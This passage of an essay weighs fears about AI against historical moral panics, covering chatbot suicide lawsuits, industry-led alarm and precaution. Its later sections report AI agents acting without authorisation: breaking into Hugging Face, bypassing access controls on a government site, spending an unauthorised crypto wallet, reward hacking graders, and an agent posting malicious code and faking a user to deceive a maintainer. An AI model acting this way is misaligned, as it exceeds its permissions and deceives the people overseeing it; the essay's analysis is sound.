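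The most serious charge concerns teenagers who have died. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help. Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no court decided what had caused her son's death. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a growing number of such suits against OpenAI, some of which blame ChatGPT for delusions and killings.

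Grady and Castro had already responded to a similar case. When a Belgian newspaper reported in 2023 that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, they called the implied causal link dangerous and compared it to nineteenth-century claims about novels. The comparison has some force, because thousands of other boys read the kind of penny dreadfuls that police found in the Coombes house, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of these users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

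But the evidence in these lawsuits is stronger than a pile of serials in a parlour. A penny dreadful was the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot responds to what a particular teenager has just disclosed, and the saved conversation shows whether it encouraged suicide, discouraged it or did both. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records of what its staff knew about the danger. This evidence may show that a chatbot responded badly to one person, and a jury may find that the chatbot contributed to a death. But it cannot show how often this happens, or whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall.

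### Fears of losing control

Other people fear that advanced AI systems will act against human intentions and escape correction. Writers who appeal to past panics often conflate this fear with worries about the young. The Conversation's *Is AI coming for our kids?* (2023) says that the idea of machines wiping out humanity prompts moral panic, and then attributes recurring panics to the way new media give young people a voice. That explanation may help account for the reaction to a comic or a song, but it is hard to see how it explains a computer scientist's fear of a system that resists being shut down.

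Hardly any of Drotner's marks of a media panic apply here. Everyone is a supposed victim, the complaint has nothing to do with high and low culture, and the harm could occur without anyone being corrupted. ConnectSafely's long list of what past panics had in common includes fears for children, bodies, morals, privacy, minds, jobs and relationships, but not loss of control over the technology. Cohen thought that a successful panic needs a target with little power to answer back, which does not describe Google or OpenAI.

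The fear of losing control of AI still resembles earlier moral panics in some ways. Newspapers illustrate it with film robots, experts offer diagnoses, and the predicted disaster is vivid and has not happened. Greco and Brown define a moral panic as resting on an irrational belief that exaggerates a threat. To apply that definition to loss of control, a critic would need an estimate of the real danger, and experts disagree enormously about how large it is.

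The evidence also changes as AI systems change. Grady and Castro reassured readers in 2023 that chatbots merely parrot existing text, and The Conversation noted that chatbots struggled to write a coherent knitting pattern. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix regard the episode as an ordinary corporate security failure and argue that talk of "rogue" AI helped to excuse it. People worried about controlling AI see it as a small example of what they had predicted. The two readings are compatible, because a company can be at fault for failing to control its system.

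### A panic led by the industry?

In most of Springhall's cases, outsiders condemned a trade and the trade defended itself. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the loudest warnings of catastrophe from AI come instead from the chief executives, leading scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They call this an inversion of Cohen's model, and say the folk devil here is an imaginary, all-powerful version of a commercial product.

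They think it benefits the companies in several ways. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power, which attracts investors. It also helps to justify huge spending on data centres and can lead to licensing rules that only large companies can afford. And it draws attention away from present harms such as pollution, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission. They think the vagueness of the term "AI" helps too, because people transfer their fear of a hypothetical superintelligence to whatever the companies are selling.

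Luccioni and LaCroix support this mainly by pointing to who benefits. They offer no internal documents or testimony that executives exaggerate on purpose, and they do not measure the danger they say people are exaggerating.

On the rival reading, insiders are warning about AI because they see test results and unreleased systems before anyone else does. Some of the warnings also came from people with nothing to sell. In 1960, decades before there was an AI industry to promote, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might pursue a purpose their makers had not really wanted. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers.

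The companies' willingness to make sacrifices is a better test of their sincerity than their statements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that Luccioni and LaCroix cite for its promises of economic growth. A binding slowdown would cost Anthropic money, which counts against the theory that the warnings are advertising. But it could also protect a leading company from competitors that are catching up, and Anthropic has continued to build more powerful systems. The motives are probably mixed, and knowing them would not settle how large the danger is.

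Businesses have courted panics before. Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton (1995), in *Rethinking 'Moral Panic' for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds*, argued that Cohen's model had become dated partly because the culture industries had learned to use moral panics. A threat of censorship brought a record, film or game free publicity, and disapproval from parents and newspapers made it more appealing to buyers who liked to think of themselves as rebels. In her research on acid house, a style of dance music that the British press linked to the drug ecstasy, Thornton found that a record company had predicted the controversy in the sleeve notes of a 1988 compilation, months before the tabloids took it up.

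These cases make Luccioni and LaCroix's account more believable. However, teenagers may want a record because it sounds dangerous, whereas a bank or a hospital does not want software that might ignore its instructions. An AI company that talks about losing control therefore risks putting off some of its best customers. The warnings would have to attract enough support from investors and governments to make up for any lost sales.

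## Whether past false alarms show that AI fears are mistaken

Some writers use the history of panics to dismiss even the fear that AI could destroy humanity. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a senior figure at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that every earlier one proved wrong. His examples include predictions of mass famine in the 1960s, the "population bomb", peak oil and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. He counts the pandemic warning as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years, but the warning was more right than wrong. A deadly pandemic arrived within months, and the 7 million figure covers only recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone.

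Arguments from past false alarms depend heavily on which alarms they include and on who decides that those alarms were false. Arguments from Springhall's cases have the same weakness.

### Springhall chose panics, not alarms

Springhall picked episodes in which the reaction looked excessive, so he would have left out any alarm that everyone now accepts as justified. His cases therefore cannot show how often alarms are false.

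Someone who argues from the panics could reply that they don't need to know how often such alarms turn out to be false, because the cases already show that confident public alarm proves little. This reply is sound, but it shows only that public alarm is weak evidence that AI is harmful, not that AI is safe.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had presented as needless scares or regulation, and compared each with later science. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks,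 such as acid rain, which had damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled.

These results depend heavily on what counts as a false alarm. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no regulator acted on it. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner also began with cases that somebody had already called false, so four out of 88 is not a base rate for alarms in general.

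Their test is still useful to apply to Springhall's cases. Penny dreadfuls would fail it because no law banned them. Horror comics would probably count as unsettled, because no one ran a study that could have shown with high confidence that they were harmless.

### Which past alarms resemble AI

AI can be compared to dangerous machines and chemicals as well as to youth entertainment, and Dickinson himself describes one such machine, the elevator. Before the 1850s, elevators mostly carried freight, and the platform could fall when a rope frayed. Elisha Otis designed a spring-loaded brake that would catch on notched guide rails if the rope failed. At an exhibition in New York in 1854, he stood on a raised platform, had an assistant cut the rope, and dropped only a few inches. Even so, a New York department store that installed a passenger elevator in 1857 later removed it because customers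 refused to ride.

Dickinson tells the elevator story as a warning to lawmakers who overreact, but he also writes of "genuine peril" and calls the fear understandable. People were right to avoid freight hoists in 1850. Elevators became safe because Otis took the danger seriously enough to build a brake, so their later safety record does not show that the early fear was foolish. The famine predictions on Lewis's list may be similar, since plant breeders averted some of the hunger by developing wheat and rice with much higher yields.

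Other warnings proved right after people had ignored them for years. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. The report dates the warning about CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, to 1974. Of the three, this warning is the most like the fear of losing control of AI, because it began as a prediction from theory. Two chemists calculated that the gases would drift upwards and destroy ozone, and other scientists did not report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until 1985.

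Moral panic theory also gives some reason to distinguish these cases from Springhall's. Garland says that moral panics involve disapproval of a moral threat, whereas fears of nuclear accidents or global warming concern "material hazards". Cohen likewise did not think that the British alarm over mad cow disease was a *moral* panic. Garland adds that the line is not sharp, because health scares often end in judgements about how other people live. Worries about losing control of AI are mostly about a material hazard, while worries about young people using it mix moral and material concerns.

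A small calculation shows how much the choice of class matters. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating probabilities from very few cases. If *s* out of *n* past cases turned out a certain way, the rule puts the chance that the next one will too at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above 0 and below 1, so a handful of cases can't make an outcome seem impossible or certain.

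The figures here are only illustrative. If none of the alarms in five of Springhall's episodes (penny gaffs, penny dreadfuls, gangster films, horror comics and video nasties) was vindicated, then *s* is 0 and *n* is 5, and the chance that the next alarm will prove justified is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Adding radiation, asbestos and CFCs makes three vindicated alarms out of eight, which raises the chance to 4/10, or 40 per cent, although nothing about AI has changed. Counting only comics and video nasties, where researchers did check some of the evidence, gives 1/4. These are all chances that an alarm proves broadly justified, not chances of a catastrophe.

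A defender of the historical argument can fairly reply that the reference class should match the specific fear. Youth entertainment is a natural place to start when judging fears about a new pastime popular with teenagers, and the low figure is a reasonable first guess. That figure is a much worse guide to the risk of losing control of AI, because no comic or film could act on its own. In his CSIS essay, Lewis also accepts that nuclear weapons once threatened humanity's existence. Since he makes that exception, he needs a reason specific to AI for not making another.

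### Measuring the danger first

The term "moral panic" already implies that the reaction exceeds the danger, so it is circular to call the alarm about AI a moral panic and then conclude that the danger must be small.

According to Garland, some criminologists made this kind of mistake in the 1970s. They used the term "moral panic" so freely that it became a way to dismiss any claim that crime was rising, even though recorded crime kept rising. Jock Young, who may have been the first of them to use the phrase in print, later helped lead a group that urged colleagues to "take crime seriously".

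In the third edition of his book, Cohen answers critics who say that nobody can measure disproportion. He agrees that there is no exact scale for suffering or for what an event symbolises, but he thinks simple research can test the main factual claims in most panics. If about 200 people a year make bogus claims for asylum, a newspaper that says they are flooding the country is exaggerating, whatever its readers think about immigration. Cohen adds that predictions can be scrutinised too.

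His reply works well for many claims about young people. Researchers used a single questionnaire to discredit the figure for how many six-year-olds had seen video nasties. The reply is harder to apply to predictions that humans will lose control of AI, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. A critic has to examine the reasoning behind the prediction and the behaviour of current systems, which takes longer than showing that a newspaper printed a wrong number.

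The label "moral panic" also carries a moral judgement. Garland thinks the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 met all the usual criteria for a moral panic. Yet when a journalist interviewed three leading scholars of moral panics six months later, all of them declined to call it one. This was partly because they were unsure how much danger remained, but Garland suspects they mainly did not want to express scepticism amid so much grief. A few years later, other writers did use the term.

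If he is right, whether scholars call a fear a moral panic depends partly on how much they sympathize with the people who are afraid. A critic of AI alarm may find it easier to accuse a technology executive of spreading panic than to accuse the parents of a dead teenager, whatever the evidence.

### Explaining a fear does not refute it

Springhall traced the panics to adults' anxieties about the future. Lewis explains fears about AI in a similar way, blaming films about nuclear war, lost faith in democratic government after 9/11 and the 2008 financial crisis, and the large audiences that frightening stories attract. He could be right about all of this and AI could still be dangerous, because explaining why people have a fear doesn't show whether it is justified.

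The explanation may also be wrong. Garland, following the criminologist Paul Rock, says that writers on moral panics often fail to show that the background anxieties existed, or that these anxieties, rather than what people were complaining about, caused the outcry. Lewis cites no survey showing, for example, that people who distrust their government are more afraid of AI.

One can explain the sceptics' views by their motives just as easily. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that many AI researchers and executives have careers, funding and shares that depend on unhindered development, and compares them with tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe. Having such motives does not show that the sceptics are wrong either.

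Motives matter when someone's alarm is the only evidence. It is then sensible to set the testimony aside and look for better evidence, whether the alarm comes from a Victorian magistrate or from a chief executive who might gain from describing a product as dangerously powerful. But the executive's motives are not a reason to dismiss a test result that outsiders can check.

### Small chances of very large harms

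Precaution can be worthwhile even when an alarm is probably false. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that a safety rule would halve its probability but cause a loss of 10 units itself. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent, since halving a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units saves 10 units on average. If the chance were 1/7, the rule would prevent an average loss of about 71 units. Someone could therefore take a low estimate of the risk from the history of panics about entertainment and still support the rule.

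Springhall's cases offer little guidance about AI fears because much less was at stake. If horror comics had been as bad as Wertham thought, America would have had more juvenile crime, and it could have restricted comics later. People who worry about losing control of AI fear a mistake that nobody could correct.

This argument lets a large enough imagined harm justify almost any precaution. A campaigner could say that a new video game has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation and demand a ban. Precautions can also do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner note that the campaign caused some deaths and diverted money from other health risks. A long halt to AI development could delay useful medicines. So the case for a precaution needs some evidence for the claimed probability of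 harm, and a good reason to think the precaution would reduce the danger.

### Evidence about AI itself

For loss-of-control worries, some of that evidence comes from the companies' own systems. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models took actions their developers had not authorised. Most dated from May or June, and according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company often did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. In both cases, the model went ahead despite expressing doubts in its written reasoning about whether the action was ethical.

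Forlini also quotes a possible explanation from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. During training, automated graders score a model's work, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. If cheating goes undetected, training can reward it. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

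Some experts expect far worse. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and even a president would be unable to stop them. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

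Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same event, said that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton also pointed out that nature has few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. These are informed judgements about the future, and nobody can yet check them against a record of similar forecasts.

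Sceptics read the incidents differently. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July, and that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server. He calls the public reaction panicked. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and hides more important issues, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* gives reporters similar advice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. The safety researchers mostly see a failure to give the systems the right goals.

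The sceptics are right that software can cause this kind of trouble without anything like human malice. But better restrictions would not remove all of the worry, because the agents still did things their developers did not want, and the developers were often slow to notice. Still, downloading hospital data falls far short of taking over the world.

If incidents like these are three times as likely when the danger of losing control is real as when it is not, they raise the 1/7 chance calculated earlier from the entertainment cases to 1/3 (odds of 1 to 6 become 3 to 6). The same evidence raises a starting chance of 4/10 to 2/3. A sceptic who thinks careless security would produce such incidents either way should leave the starting figure unchanged. The factor of three is invented, but people do disagree about how large it should be, and studying old panics will not settle that.

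### How the old panics can still help

The panics are more useful as examples of bad reasoning than for estimating probabilities. People often concluded too much from a single vivid case. In Toronto, Christiano told a vivid story about an agent running on Anthropic's Claude during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field relates it, the agent posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the request was reasonable. One such case is enough to show that this behaviour is possible, but to judge how common it is, researchers also need to know how many times similar agents did similar work without trouble. The same is true of OpenAI's 19 cases.

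Another mistake was to make claims about causes on weak evidence. Victorians blamed penny dreadfuls for a murder because police found some in the house. Bengio's suggestion about careless graders is more plausible, but it also needs testing. AI developers can test it by training two copies of the same model, one with a grader that misses cheating and one with a grader that catches it, and comparing what the copies do. The Victorians couldn't run this kind of test on people, and researchers today can't either, so claims about how chatbots affect young people will probably stay uncertain for longer.

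The elevator laws that Dickinson collects were of mixed value. Some required safety clutches and automatic doors, which dealt with falling cars and open shafts. Many states made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, which is slower than walking pace. New York barred women from the job before seven in the morning. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should usually leave new technology to the courts, but the safety clutch is a good argument for some rules. Lawmakers considering a rule for AI could ask which known failure it would prevent. That would be easier to answer for a requirement to keep agents off the live internet during testing than for a ban drafted in the week after a frightening story.
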